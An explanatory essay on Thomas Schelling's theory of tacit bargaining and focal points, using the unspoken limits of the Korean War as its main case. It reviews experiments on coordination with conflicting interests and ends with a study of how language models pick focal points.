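# Schelling's Tacit Bargaining, the Limits of the Korean War, and Limits on AI between Rival Powers

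## What was the Korean War, and in what sense was it limited?

The Korean War between North and South Korea began on 25 June 1950 and stopped with an armistice on 27 July 1953. The United States led a United Nations force on the southern side. China fought on the northern side, and the Soviet Union armed the North and secretly sent pilots. Hundreds of thousands of soldiers died, but the great powers held back much of their military force. The United States did not bomb China, the communist side did not attack American bases in Japan, and nobody used a nuclear weapon. No treaty set these limits. The American economist Thomas Schelling made the war his main example of how enemies can arrive at limits without negotiating them, a problem the United States and China now face in artificial intelligence.

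### Who fought, and what each wanted

Korea had been a Japanese colony for a generation when Japan collapsed in August 1945. Stalin agreed to divide the peninsula with the United States at the 38th parallel. The Red Army halted there on his order, weeks before American troops arrived on the other side, according to Slantchev's university lecture notes, *National Security Strategy* (2014). By the end of 1948 each half had its own government, with Kim Il Sung leading a communist one in Pyongyang and Syngman Rhee a Western-aligned one in Seoul. Both claimed the whole peninsula, and their troops clashed repeatedly along the parallel (Ellis 2026, *The United States and the Causes of War*). The Soviet and American armies had left by 1949, but each country kept supplying the government it backed. Slantchev estimates that fighting in Korea killed over 100,000 people before the North invaded.

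The stakes were total for the two Koreas, since each wanted to absorb the other. Kim needed Soviet weapons to do so, and Stalin approved his plan only in April 1950, once he had assurances that the United States would stay out. In Slantchev's view, Kim initiated the invasion, and President Harry Truman was wrong to see it as a Soviet test of the West. Truman acted on that belief and committed American air, naval and ground forces within a week of the invasion.

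The Americans fought as part of a United Nations Command, led at first by General Douglas MacArthur. By the end of 1950 the command included troops from fifteen countries, according to the U.S. Army's *The Korean War*. Its purpose changed twice. In June 1950 the Security Council asked members to help repel the attack. In October, with the North Korean army fleeing, the aim became a single, non-communist Korea. After China drove the UN forces back, the Truman administration gave up on unification to avoid a third world war with China and the Soviet Union, according to the Eisenhower Library's overview of the war.

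According to the U.S. Army's account, China entered the war to save the North Korean regime and to keep an American ally off its border. Slantchev says China was also motivated by Stalin's urging and by Truman's decision to protect Taiwan, where Mao Zedong's defeated Nationalist rivals had fled. China called its soldiers "volunteers", but they were regular troops under regular commanders.

The Soviet Union wanted its side to survive but did not want an open war with the United States. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Russians in MiG Alley* (1991), which draws on accounts that Soviet veterans began to publish in 1989, Stalin withdrew Soviet advisers from North Korean divisions for fear that the enemy might capture one, and he went back on a promise to Mao to handle the air war. He did send fighter units, which flew from Chinese airfields. Their planes had North Korean markings,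 and the pilots wore North Korean uniforms. The pilots were ordered to speak Korean on the radio, but few of them could, so they carried cards with the phrases spelled out in Russian letters. Slantchev dates their arrival to 1951, but the Soviet corps commander's account, the Wilson Center's *Report from the 64th Fighter Aviation Corps of the Soviet Air Forces* (1953), has the first two divisions on duty in November 1950. By the veterans' accounts, some 70,000 Soviet air defence troops served along the Chinese border during the war.

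### The course of the war

Nearly all the movement came in the first twelve months. The dates here follow the U.S. Army history.

- **25 June 1950.** North Korea invades across the 38th parallel. Seoul falls within three days, and by early August the defenders hold only a 140-mile perimeter around the port of Pusan.
- **15 September 1950.** MacArthur lands troops at Inchon, far behind the North Korean front. The invading army breaks up, and the UN side retakes Seoul before the end of the month.
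- **October 1950.** UN forces cross the parallel and take Pyongyang on the 19th. A South Korean unit reaches the Chinese border on the 26th.
- **Late November 1950.** After smaller clashes in October, about 300,000 Chinese troops attack. By mid-December the UN army is back below the parallel, and on 4 January 1951 it abandons Seoul.
- **January to June 1951.** The UN army recovers under General Matthew Ridgway, retakes Seoul in March and stops two large Chinese offensives in April and May. Truman dismisses MacArthur on 11 April. By mid-June most of the front lies a little north of the parallel.
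- **10 July 1951.** Armistice talks open. The two sides fight on for two more years, mainly over hills and outposts, while the negotiators argue about the ceasefire line and then about prisoners of war.
- **27 July 1953.** The two sides sign an armistice. The ceasefire line roughly follows the front, from forty miles above the parallel on the east coast to twenty miles below it on the west. North Korea ends with about 1,500 square miles less than it had before the war.

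### The places

Korea is a peninsula extending south from the Asian mainland, with the Yellow Sea to the west and the Sea of Japan to the east. Almost all of its land border is with Manchuria, the industrial north-east of China, and the Yalu River forms the longer, western part of that border. During the war, bridges across the Yalu carried Chinese troops and supplies into Korea, power stations on the river supplied electricity to both sides, and Chinese and Soviet fighters flew from airfields just across the river in China.

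The Korean peninsula narrows south of the Yalu to a "waist" roughly a hundred miles across, from near Pyongyang to the port of Wonsan on the east coast. An army that stopped there would have had a much shorter line to hold than one that stopped farther north or south. The 38th parallel lies south of the waist. It cuts the peninsula about in half and follows no river, ridge or old provincial border. Seoul is only about thirty miles south of the parallel, and Inchon is Seoul's port on the Yellow Sea.

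Pusan is in the south-eastern corner of Korea, at the opposite end of the country from the Yalu. It was South Korea's main port, and most of the UN army's food, ammunition and vehicles came through it. The United States still occupied Japan, across the strait from Pusan, when the war began. MacArthur had his headquarters in Tokyo, the first American divisions to fight came from garrisons in Japan, and American aircraft flew from Japanese bases throughout the war. Japan was a rear area close to the fighting that the enemy had reason to attack, roughly as Manchuria was for the Chinese.

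### Limited war, sanctuary and escalation

In a limited war, at least one side chooses not to use weapons it has, or not to attack targets or territory it could reach. A country without bombers is therefore not showing restraint when it drops no bombs. Schelling observed in *Arms and Influence* (1966), which Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) excerpts at length, that people had mostly used the phrase "limited war" more narrowly, for a war in which the homelands of the two main adversaries stayed untouched.

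Neither definition depends on how fierce the fighting is. Schelling compared the density of men and fire in Korea with the campaigns of the two world wars, and wrote that within its limits the war was "all out". The war was limited between the great powers but close to a total war for the two Koreas. China, Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States escaped attack, but the limits did little to protect Koreans, whose homeland was the battlefield. The largest air raid of the war hit Pyongyang in August 1952, more than a year after the armistice talks had begun.

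A sanctuary is territory that one side uses to support a war and that the other side refrains from attacking. Manchuria was a sanctuary for China and for the Soviet pilots, and Japan was one for the United States. The term describes what the enemy does, whatever its reasons, and does not imply a promise.

Escalation, in the terms Schelling uses in the Isegoria excerpts, is a step that widens or intensifies a war by dropping a restraint or crossing a threshold. Attacking a country that the war has so far spared crosses a threshold, while sending another division to the same front does not. China's entry and the UN advance into North Korea were both escalations. On 30 December 1950, with his army in retreat, MacArthur proposed further escalation through air and naval attacks on mainland China and the use of Chinese Nationalist troops, but Washington refused all of these proposals.

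The table lists the main limits that held for most of the war.

| Kind | Limit | Who observed it |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | No bombing of Manchuria or the rest of China | United States and its UN allies |
| Territory | Soviet fighters stay over communist-held land and away from the Yellow Sea | Soviet Union |
| Weapons | No nuclear weapons | United States and Soviet Union |
| Targets | No attacks on bases in Japan | China, North Korea, Soviet Union |
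| Targets | No attacks on American ships at sea, except from guns on shore | China, North Korea, Soviet Union |
| Targets | No bombing of South Korea, above all of Pusan | China, North Korea, Soviet Union |
| Participants | No Chinese Nationalist troops | United States |
| Participants | No open Soviet part in the fighting | Soviet Union |

Most of these entries come from Schelling's own list, but the limits were less clear in practice. North Korea used a regiment of attack planes in the June 1950 invasion, as Air & Space Forces Magazine records, and American aircraft soon destroyed most of its small air force. Weakness may therefore have spared the South from bombing as much as restraint did, at least until China and the Soviet Union brought in aircraft of their own. American pilots had orders not to cross the Yalu except in limited circumstances, but some crossed it anyway in pursuit of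 enemy fighters, and a few destroyed their gun-camera film to hide it, according to RealClearHistory's *Korean War's Ghost Pilots and Mystery Planes* (2012). The last limit in the table was only partly observed, since Soviet airmen were in combat for most of the war. Moscow did withhold its ground troops and bombers, and it never openly declared that it was fighting.

### Thomas Schelling

Schelling (1921–2016) worked in government until 1953, first on the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid for rebuilding Europe, and then in the White House and the president's Executive Office. He left to teach economics at Yale. His *Bargaining, communication, and limited war* (1957) appeared in the first issue of the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, and he reprinted it as the third chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). According to Military Strategy Magazine's *On Schelling and the Fallacy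 of Positive Doctrines*, he sent a copy before publication to Bernard Brodie, one of the first American theorists of nuclear strategy, who replied that he had dealt with many of the same issues years earlier. Schelling shared the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences in 2005, and the game theorist Roger Myerson later called the book an important classic of social theory in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009).

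Schelling's chapter opens with the remark that "limited war requires limits". Both sides must agree to those limits in some way, or at least accept them, but countries at war can hardly talk, and each may fear that an offer to negotiate will look like weakness. Schelling argued that they can still bargain tacitly, through what they do and what they expect of each other. He thought they tend to settle on what he called a focal point, a line that stands out so clearly that each expects the other to stop there.

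Korea takes up little more than a page of the chapter, but it provides much of the evidence that limited war is possible. In the 1980 printing of the book, Schelling (1980) concedes that the limits in Korea and the absence of poison gas from the Second World War make a better case for that possibility than all his reasoning does. He claimed only that people could use the theory to work out where to look for a limit, not how likely two enemies were to find one.

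## How can rivals agree on a limit without talking?

Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) builds its account of limited war from a case without conflict. A man and his wife lose each other in a department store, with no plan for where to meet. Each will go where they expect the other to go, which depends on where the other expects to find them, and so on without end.

The couple cannot end this chain by logic alone. If each expects the other at the north entrance, both will go there and meet, but the same is true of the shoe department. They need a place so obvious that each is sure the other finds it obvious too. The lost-and-found counter might serve as this focal point if the store has only one, even if it is far from both of them and unpleasant to wait at.

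### Puzzles with a common interest

Schelling tested the idea with puzzles that people answered separately, on the understanding that they would win only if their answers matched. The table shows six of the puzzles. The last column, calculated here from his counts, gives the chance that two random respondents would both have given the most common answer.

| Puzzle | Leading answer | Who chose it | Chance for a pair |
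|---|---|---|---|
| Name heads or tails | Heads | 36 of 42 | 73% |
| Tick one of sixteen squares in a grid | Top left | 24 of 41 | 34% |
| Write any positive number | 1 | Two-fifths | About 15% |
| Name a sum of money | $1,000,000 | 12 of 41 | 8% |
| Split $100 into piles A and B | $50 and $50 | 36 of 41 | 77% |
| Vote for the winner of a second ballot | Robinson, who led the first ballot by one vote | 20 of 22 | 82% |

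Two people succeed only if they choose the same answer, so their chance of success is roughly the square of the share of people who choose the most popular one. In the best-known puzzle, two people must meet in New York City without being told where or when. A majority of Schelling's respondents chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. If the majority was slim, two respondents would have met only a little more than a quarter of the time, which is still remarkable in a city that size. In the grid of squares, two people guessing at random would have matched 6% of the time, compared with at least 34% for Schelling's respondents.

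These figures are suggestive at best, and Schelling called the sample unscientific. About forty people answered most of the puzzles, apparently in New Haven, Connecticut, where trains to New York arrive at Grand Central. He does not say that he paid any prizes, but later researchers repeated such puzzles under controlled conditions with real money.

### Why a focal point has to be unique

Most of the winning answers were conspicuous in some way, but Schelling found that they also had to be unique. In another of his puzzles, two parachutists land in unfamiliar country, each with a copy of the same map, and must find each other quickly to be rescued. On one map, seven of eight respondents went to the bridge. On a map with one house and many crossroads, eleven people went to the house, and four others each chose a different crossroads. When Schelling drew a map with many houses and a single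 crossroads, people went to the crossroads.

If the map has three similar houses, two people who both decide to meet "at a house" have only one chance in three of choosing the same one. Anyone who sees this will look for something that occurs only once, such as a single crossroads, even if the houses are more prominent.

People can be very good at finding a difference between such candidates. In another version of the voting puzzle, Jones and Robinson tied on the first ballot with 28 votes each. Schelling meant to show that a tie would leave the voters stuck, but 16 of 18 voted for Jones, apparently because his name came earlier on the list. The result supports the general idea but also exposes a weakness in it, since Schelling had written the puzzle himself and still did not foresee the focal point. It is much easier to explain afterwards why an answer stood out than to name it beforehand,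 and he conceded that any answer is "correct" if enough people think so.

What stands out also depends on who is looking. Schelling wrote that people lost on a circular plain may well head for its centre, but that on an irregular plain only someone with mathematical training would think of the centre of gravity. That person would meet a partner there only if the partner had the same training. Two enemy governments may have less in common than two residents of New Haven. Myerson thinks ideas of justice can also work as focal points, but he says that people on each side of international conflicts have regularly failed to understand what the other side considers just. *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006) goes further and describes Schelling's writing on bargaining as typical of an American tendency to substitute technical fixes and military force for political insight. The fact that people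 solved Schelling's puzzles doesn't refute that criticism, because they already had so much in common.

### What changes when the players want different things

Now suppose the parachutists dislike walking. Each would rather meet close to where he landed, but both still need to meet. This is a mixed-motive game, in which the sides want different outcomes but both lose if they fail to coordinate. If the map has one obvious meeting place, the man who landed farther from it has the longer walk. He may think this unfair, but he can't propose another place, and if he goes to one he will be there alone.

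Being unable to communicate can even be an advantage. In one version of the puzzle, A knew where B had landed, B did not know where A was, and both knew this. Most people in B's position stayed put, and nearly everyone in A's position walked the whole way to B. A parachutist whose radio could send but not receive would do better still, because he could announce that he was not moving and his partner could not argue with him.

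In Schelling's simplest mixed-motive game, two players, A and B, each choose heads or tails without talking, and they win money only if their choices match.

| | B chooses heads | B chooses tails |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses heads** | A gets $3, B gets $2 | Nothing for either |
| **A chooses tails** | Nothing for either | A gets $2, B gets $3 |

Game theorists would look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a choice for each player such that neither could gain by changing only his own. Myerson explains that any other prediction would be wrong if the players believed it, because at least one of them would do something different. This game has two equilibria without randomness, one where both choose heads and one where both choose tails. A prefers heads and B prefers tails, but both prefer either result to a mismatch.

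The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which both players choose at random. If A chooses heads with probability *p*, B can expect 2*p* dollars from heads and 3(1 − *p*) from tails, which are equal when *p* = 3/5. If B chooses heads with probability *q*, A can expect 3*q* dollars from heads and 2(1 − *q*) from tails, which are equal when *q* = 2/5. These probabilities form an equilibrium because neither player can gain by changing only his own. Each player chooses the side that favours him 60% of the time, so they match only 48% of the time (3/5 × 2/5, plus 2/5 × 3/5), and each can expect $1.20. Each would average $1.25 if both tossed fair coins, but that is not an equilibrium, because if B tossed a coin, A could average $1.50 by always choosing heads.

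The payoffs don't favour heads over tails, because the game stays the same if A and B swap places and heads and tails swap names. Myerson describes a rival approach by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, two of the game theorists who built on Schelling's work. They looked for a rule that would pick out one equilibrium in every game from the payoffs alone. Such a rule has to treat A and B alike here, so it can recommend only the mixed equilibrium and its $1.20. Real players can use things that the payoffs leave out, such as the habit of saying "heads or tails" in that order.

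Most of Schelling's respondents chose heads: 16 of the 22 who played A and 15 of the 22 who played B. If every A had played every B, both would have chosen heads in 50% of the games and tails in another 9%. A would have averaged $1.66 and B $1.25. As Schelling wrote, the players together did substantially better than at random, but A collected almost all of the gain, and B did no better than if both sides had tossed coins.

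B could not have done better by holding out for tails, however, because against these opponents heads was worth $1.45 to B on average and tails only $0.82. The seven Bs who insisted on tails mostly hurt themselves as well as A. The conflict may still have made coordination harder. Respondents would have matched 75% of the time when both sides got the same prize but only 58% when the prizes differed, though with samples this small the gap is only weak evidence.

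Players coordinated better when they had a stronger convention to follow. Schelling asked three players, called A, B and C, to write those three letters in any order. If all three lists matched, the player whose letter came first got $3, the next got $2 and the last got $1. Nine of 12 As, 10 of 12 Bs and 14 of 16 Cs wrote ABC, so a random trio would have agreed on it 55% of the time. Three lists written at random would match less than 3% of the time. The Cs had the least to gain from alphabetical order, yet they followed it slightly more often than the others.

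Other players accepted a worse share for even weaker reasons. In one game, one side proposed the letter R, its most profitable choice, just before the organiser forbade further communication. Eight of nine people on the other side chose R, although it was one of their least profitable letters, because it was the only letter anyone had proposed. In another game, a man had lost $16 and the finder wanted half of it. A mediator suggested $11 for the owner and $5 for the finder and then left. All fifteen respondents wrote down those sums.

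Extra information could weaken a focal point. Schelling told pairs of people with incomes of $100 and $150 that they had to cover a $25 tax between them without discussing it. Most settled on $10 and $15, in proportion to income. When he added details about family size and spending habits, the incomes were no longer the only figures that seemed relevant, and most people fell back on an equal split.

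### The two commanders and the river

In the puzzle closest to war, two commanders start at different points on a map like the parachutists'. Each wants as much territory as he can get without a fight, and each must send out his troops with orders to hold a particular line. If the lines overlap or leave an appreciable gap between them, the troops fight and both sides suffer. The commanders avoid a battle only if they choose the same line, or very nearly the same, and that line may give either of them more of the land.

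Most chose the river. Schelling reports 14 of 22 on one side and 14 of 23 on the other, but the 23 is almost certainly a misprint for 21. He goes on to say that 15 people avoided the river and that they formed 8 × 7 possible pairs. Eight of them were on the first side, so the second side had 7, which makes 21 with the 14 who chose the river.

On the corrected count, a random pair would meet at the river 42% of the time (14/22 × 14/21). The people who avoided the river drew 14 different lines, and only one of their 56 possible pairs agreed, so more than half of all pairs would have fought. The river was still by far the best choice for a single commander. On the side with 22 players, choosing it gave a two-in-three chance of avoiding a fight, while the average chance for those who chose something else was below one in a hundred. The experiment is therefore much better evidence for Schelling's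 claim about where to look for a limit than for optimism that rivals will agree on one.

In Schelling's view, the river was a better boundary than a road because the map had only one river. It had several roads, so neither commander could tell which one the other would pick.

### Why focal points still matter when the sides can talk

The commanders in the puzzle had one attempt and no contact. Schelling thought a river or a round number would still matter between real enemies, who can watch each other, adjust, send messages and sometimes negotiate. For example, a car salesman who works out his "rock-bottom" price as $2,507.63 will usually end up giving away the $7.63. During the Second World War, governments considered many formulas for funding UNRRA, the United Nations relief agency, and settled on 1% of each country's gross national product. A few years after the war, several Middle Eastern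 oil agreements quickly converged on a fifty-fifty split of royalties.

Schelling starts with the range of outcomes that both sides would prefer to no agreement. At any point in that range, at least one side would give a little more ground if it had to, and the other side often knows this. So neither has a logical reason to stop pushing for more. The bargaining ends at a point from which neither expects the other to retreat. At a conspicuous point, a negotiator can at least argue "If not here, where?", but he can hardly explain why he is making a stand at a point that looks like all the others around it.

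The same reasoning explains why a retreat needs a recognisable stopping place. A negotiator who has been demanding 60% can fall back to 50% and hold there, but if he falls back to 49%, the other side will assume he is still sliding. An army that retreats to a river can expect its enemy to believe it will make a stand there. If it retreats a mile past the river, it has no such line, and the enemy has reason to keep pushing. The river also helps the attacker, because he can advance that far without convincing the defender that he wants everything. Schelling applied this to old boundaries and even to parallels of latitude, including the 38th in Korea.

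Myerson uses a similar argument to explain why countries defend their borders so fiercely. A country may react strongly to a tiny violation because a weak reaction could lead others to expect it to surrender much more. This makes an agreed border stable, but it is dangerous for two neighbours to draw the line in slightly different places, because what one regards as defence will look like aggression to the other.

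The evidence on negotiations is weaker than the evidence on puzzles. Negotiators may agree on a fifty-fifty split because it is conspicuous, but they may also agree on it because they think it fair or because the two sides are about equally strong. Schelling answered that people choose the same split when they cannot communicate, so conspicuousness alone can produce agreement. That shows that it could have decided a given negotiation, but not that it did. He admitted, for example, that the UNRRA formula was also the one the United States preferred at the time.

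A focal point also doesn't remove the advantage of a skilled or powerful negotiator, who may just do his work earlier. A committee dividing "dues" will think of different precedents from one dividing "taxes", and the outcome may depend on which statistics its staff have prepared. Someone who dislikes the obvious answer can also obscure it with other definitions and figures, as Schelling did with his tax puzzle.

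### Where to look for a limit in war

One of Schelling's two conclusions about limited war is that the terms of a tacit agreement must differ in kind from the alternatives, the way "none" differs from "some". If they differ only in degree, the way ten differs from twelve, the other side will wonder why the number should not be eleven or twenty.

His main example was poison gas in the Second World War. Each side could guess that the other had the rule "no gas" in mind, but "some gas" would have left open how much, where and under what conditions. The two sides might have allowed gas only against soldiers, only in defence, only in shells or only after a warning. Some of these rules might have made sense, and several might have been fairer. But both sides would have had to think of the same one, and a failed first attempt could have ruined the chance of any limit.

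The gas example is less clear-cut than Schelling made it sound. He says gas was not used, but Japan used it in China, against an enemy that could hardly reply in kind, so fear of retaliation may explain much of the restraint elsewhere. Schelling also acknowledged that the agreement had antecedents. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had prohibited the use of gas in war, so governments did not have to guess the rule. Still, Schelling's argument explains why the limit was no gas rather than a reduced amount, which fear of retaliation alone does not. A treaty that had already set the limit at zero would have made zero stand out more.

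Schelling found the same pattern in other conflicts. In Indochina, the United States gave the French equipment but sent no people to fight. He thought it could have added air forces and still shown that it would stop there, because an air force is different in kind from an army. But it could not have sent a few ground troops and convincingly promised to send no more. In China, the Taiwan Strait was the line between the Communist and Nationalist forces. Water is a good obstacle to an attack, but Schelling thought it mattered just as much that an island is a single unit. If the Nationalists had given up part of Taiwan or kept part of the mainland, nobody could have said where the next retreat or advance would end. He also applied this reasoning to atomic weapons.

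Schelling also concluded that the sides may have to accept a line that is unfair to one of them, or even inconvenient for both. For example, if the parachutists land close together but far from the only house on the map, they may both walk all the way to the house because neither knows the other is nearby. In war, a government that dislikes the available line must compare it with having no line. He thought that one or both sides might accept a limited defeat rather than break the existing rules, because they could not be sure of finding new ones in time to stop the war from spreading.

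This is also why Schelling worried about retaliation at a place of the retaliator's choosing. A local attack defines a place, and both sides may be able to keep the fighting inside it. If the victim strikes back somewhere else, the attacker has to guess the new boundaries and may have very little time to do so. Schelling described the setting for all such bargaining as "a lumpy, discrete world", in which the two sides have only a few places to stop and cannot choose where those places are.

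### What rivals can prepare in advance

Schelling also asked what two enemies could do before a war to make a limit easier to find. His first suggestion was to keep channels of communication open. Besides a working telephone line, each side needs to know who will send and receive messages, on whose authority, and who takes over if those people are killed or their equipment is destroyed. In a nuclear war, each government might have only a moment to decide whether the other was still holding back, and could miss it during twelve hours of confusion about how to make contact.

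Schelling also recommended considering mediators or referees. The puzzle about the lost $16 shows how much influence a neutral suggestion can have, but its two players already knew and respected the mediator. Enemies cannot easily agree on such a person once fighting has begun. He thought even a little practice with mediators beforehand would help.

A rival may still have a good reason to refuse to prepare. In the 1950s the United States threatened to answer a local attack with atomic weapons, and it was more likely to carry out the threat if it believed that the resulting war would stay limited. The Soviet Union knew this, so it might have preferred to leave the limits unclear to make the United States more cautious. Schelling again used the parachutists to explain. If one of them is sure that they can find each other on the ground, he may be careless with the plane, so the other may refuse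 to discuss a meeting place to keep him careful. If the plane fails anyway, both will be worse off for not having agreed on one.

A proposal can get around some of this reluctance, because it can coordinate two people even if only one of them makes it. Suppose that before the plane is in any trouble, one man remarks that he would head for the highest hill if he ever had to meet somebody down there. The other thinks this is a stupid idea because climbing hurts his legs, but he says nothing. When they have to jump, both remember the remark and each knows that the other remembers it, so both will probably go to the hill. Rejecting the idea aloud would not have undone the proposal, because it would have shown that the second man had heard it. He would have had to name another hill.

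## Do people find focal points when their interests conflict?

People do find focal points when their interests conflict, but far less reliably than when they want the same thing. Economists have tested this since the early 1990s, mostly with university students playing for small sums. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues gave students a strong cue for dividing two prizes (*Focal Points and Payoff Information in Tacit Bargaining*, 2017). Two randomly chosen players had an 80% chance of agreeing when the prizes were worth the same. When one prize was worth £1 more, so both players preferred it, the chance fell to 58%.

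### Picking and coordinating

Two people who both answer "heads" may have thought about each other, or they may have written down the first thing that came to mind. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, separated these explanations by changing the instructions. According to the American Economic Association's *Can Schelling's focal points help us understand high-stakes negotiations?* (2017), people who only had to name a year often gave their year of birth, and many who had to name a city in England gave their home town. When matching an anonymous partner's answer would earn them money, most chose 1990, which was then the current year, and London for the city.

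Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues later ran similar questions in Amsterdam and Nottingham. One question offered a choice between winning champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. The chance that two random players gave the same answer was 29% among people who simply picked a prize and 87% among people who were trying to match. These figures are converted from an index in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026), which multiplies the chance of a match by the number of options. People can evidently set aside their own taste and work out what a stranger will expect. But in these questions nobody had a reason to care which answer they matched on.

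### What a dollar's difference does

In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008), Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich asked people to choose one of two Chicago skyscrapers, with a prize only if a partner chose the same one. When the prizes were equal, 90% of 60 people chose the Sears Tower, the more famous building, so a random pair would have matched 82% of the time. In another version, a matching pair would get $101 for one player and $100 for the other, and the building they chose determined who got more. Only 60% of 99 people chose the Sears Tower in this version. If both sides did so equally often, a random pair would have matched 52% of the time, compared with 50% if they had tossed coins.

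This result counts against Schelling's expectation that players would accept the smaller share when agreement mattered much more to them than the difference between the shares. Here a player risked $100 to gain an extra $1. The instructions in Crawford and colleagues' web appendix show that the money was imaginary, and people may be careless with imaginary money. But it was imaginary in both versions, so that can't easily explain the gap between them. In other two-option games that Crawford and colleagues ran, payoff differences as small as 2% made players coordinate less often than if they had chosen at random.

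Higher stakes do not seem to help people coordinate when their interests conflict. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that larger prizes improved coordination on the prominent option when the payoffs were symmetric, but made no difference when the payoffs were asymmetric.

### Discs on a bargaining table

*Focal points in tacit bargaining problems* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2013) reports a more hopeful result. Two players sat on opposite sides of a board with valuable discs on it, and each secretly claimed some of the discs. Each player kept what they had claimed unless both had claimed the same disc, in which case neither got anything. A disc's position had no effect on its value, yet players agreed more often when the layout suggested a division, even when their interests conflicted.

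The 2017 experiment used a simpler board with two discs. At the University of East Anglia, 118 students each played 30 versions and learned the results only at the end. In half of the layouts each player had one disc nearby, and in the other half both discs lay midway between the players. The table shows the chance that two random players avoided claiming the same disc.

| What the discs were worth | One disc near each player | Both discs midway |
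|---|---|---|
| £10 each | 80% | 48% |
| £10 and £11, both players prefer the same disc | 58% | 47% |
| A larger gap, both players prefer the same disc | 52% | 47% |
| £10 and £11, players know only their own values | 52% | 48% |
| £10 and £11, neither player knows which is which | 64% | 50% |

(The manuscript gives the larger gap as £6 and £15 in one place and as £5 and £16 in another.)

The layout helped in every row, adding 32 percentage points when the players had no conflict, 11 when they disagreed over £1, and only 5 when they disagreed over more.

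Isoni and colleagues added the last two rows because they suspected that laboratory games make conflict too obvious. Real negotiators rarely know exactly what a deal is worth to the other side. The researchers expected players with less information to rely more on the layout, but players who knew only their own values did slightly worse than players who knew everything. About two-thirds of those who claimed a single disc took the one worth more to them, although their partner could not know which disc that was. Governments are often in the same position, since they know their own interests much better than a rival's.

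Conflict usually comes with inequality, because one player ends up with more. *The pizza night game* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) separated the two in an experiment with 200 students. In one version, both discs were worth £13 to one player and £8 to the other, so the payoffs were unequal but neither player had a reason to prefer either disc. Among players who claimed exactly one disc, a random pair would have agreed 88% of the time when the values were all equal, 83% when they were unequal without conflict, and 53% when the players wanted the same disc. (These rates are calculated here from the published counts.) People will follow a cue that leaves them with less than the other player, as Schelling thought, provided that no other agreement would give them more.

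When both players wanted the same disc, they failed more often because both gave way than because both insisted. The more valuable disc lay nearer to one player, and the less valuable one nearer to the other. Of the players who stood to lose from this layout, 70% claimed the disc nearer to them, compared with 57% of those who stood to gain. At these rates, both players in a random pair would have claimed the more valuable disc 17% of the time and the less valuable one 30% of the time. *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (Isoni and Sugden, 2025) reports a later experiment in which some players again refused an advantage that the layout offered them.

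Players probably coordinated better in the disc games than on the skyscraper question because the games presented the problem as dividing things up, and the layout connected each disc with one of the players. In the skyscraper question both players had to name the same thing, and the fame of the Sears Tower has nothing to do with either of them. A boundary between two armies is more like the disc games, because each side keeps the land behind its own line. A ban that both sides must observe, like the one on poison gas, is closer to the skyscraper question. The experiments didn't test this comparison, but it suggests that territorial limits may be easier to find than limits on weapons.

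### Two ways of thinking about the same game

Economists have two main explanations for how people play these games. Suppose Ann and Ben face two discs, one worth £11 near Ann and one worth £10 near Ben.

In level-k thinking, each player reasons a fixed number of steps ahead. The reasoning starts from an imaginary naive player, at level 0, who tends to go for the more valuable disc.

1. A level-1 player expects a level-0 partner to claim the £11 disc, so she takes the £10 disc.
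2. A level-2 player expects a level-1 partner to take the £10 disc, so she claims the £11 disc.
3. A level-3 player expects a level-2 partner to claim the £11 disc, so she takes the £10 disc, and so on.

If a share *λ* of such players claim the £11 disc, two of them agree with probability 2*λ*(1 − *λ*), which is at most one half. None of them considers where the discs are, because in this theory position only breaks ties. If both discs are worth £10, a level-1 player expects a naive partner to take the disc nearest to himself, so she takes the other one, and everybody agrees.

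Level-k thinking can also explain why so many players gave way. Suppose a level-1 player believes her partner will claim the £11 disc with probability *p*. She can expect 10*p* pounds from claiming the £10 disc and 11(1 − *p*) pounds from claiming the £11 disc, so she gives way if *p* is above 52%. With discs worth £6 and £15, she gives way only if *p* is above 71%. This fits the 2017 results, where 42% of single-disc claims were for the more valuable disc when the gap was £1 and 54% when the gap was larger.

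In team reasoning, Ann asks what rule would serve both of them if they both followed it.

1. She uses only what both players know, and know that the other knows.
2. She rejects "claim the more valuable disc", because they would both claim the same one.
3. "Take the near disc" and "take the far disc" would both work, but the first is more obvious.
4. She takes the near disc and expects Ben to have reasoned the same way, even though he gets £1 less.

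Two team reasoners always agree in this game. A team reasoner paired with a level-k thinker may not.

Neither theory fits all the evidence. Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, gave players three options and again paid them only if both chose the same one. The first option paid one player 10 and the other 9, and the second reversed those amounts. When the third option paid 9 to each, 69% of players chose it, although level-k theory predicts that nobody above level 0 would. When it paid 9 and 8, it was still the only option without a mirror image, so team reasoners should have chosen it, but only 5.6% of players did. Schelling thought rivals might settle on a line that was inconvenient for both, but almost nobody in this game chose such an option. His claim may still hold for a river or a coast, since only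 the payoffs made the third option stand out.

Most players can probably switch between the two ways of reasoning. Van Elten and Penczynski, who studied players' reasoning directly, found more team reasoning when interests coincided and more level-k thinking when they conflicted. Team reasoning is also easier for people who think of themselves as "we", perhaps because they belong to the same group or face the same fate. Two hostile governments have little reason to think of themselves this way, apart from the prospect of a nuclear war that would ruin both.

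### Do language models see the same focal points?

Aharon and colleagues gave the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions to more than 20 language models, including versions of Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-oss. Each model answered every question 90 times, with the options in three different orders. The models often agreed with one another at least as well as people did. But when the researchers pooled the main Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss models, the group coordinated clearly worse than people did on the Nottingham questions. Models agreed more with others from the same family than with those from different families.

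The models failed where the obvious answer depended on ordinary human experience. In the question about prizes, people who were trying to match chose money. The models most often chose chocolate, and two of their answers matched only 54% of the time. Another question offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People chose Florida, while the models tended to choose the first option listed, which doesn't help if the other player sees a different order. People guessing a partner's choice among 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000 mostly said 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number, which few people would notice.

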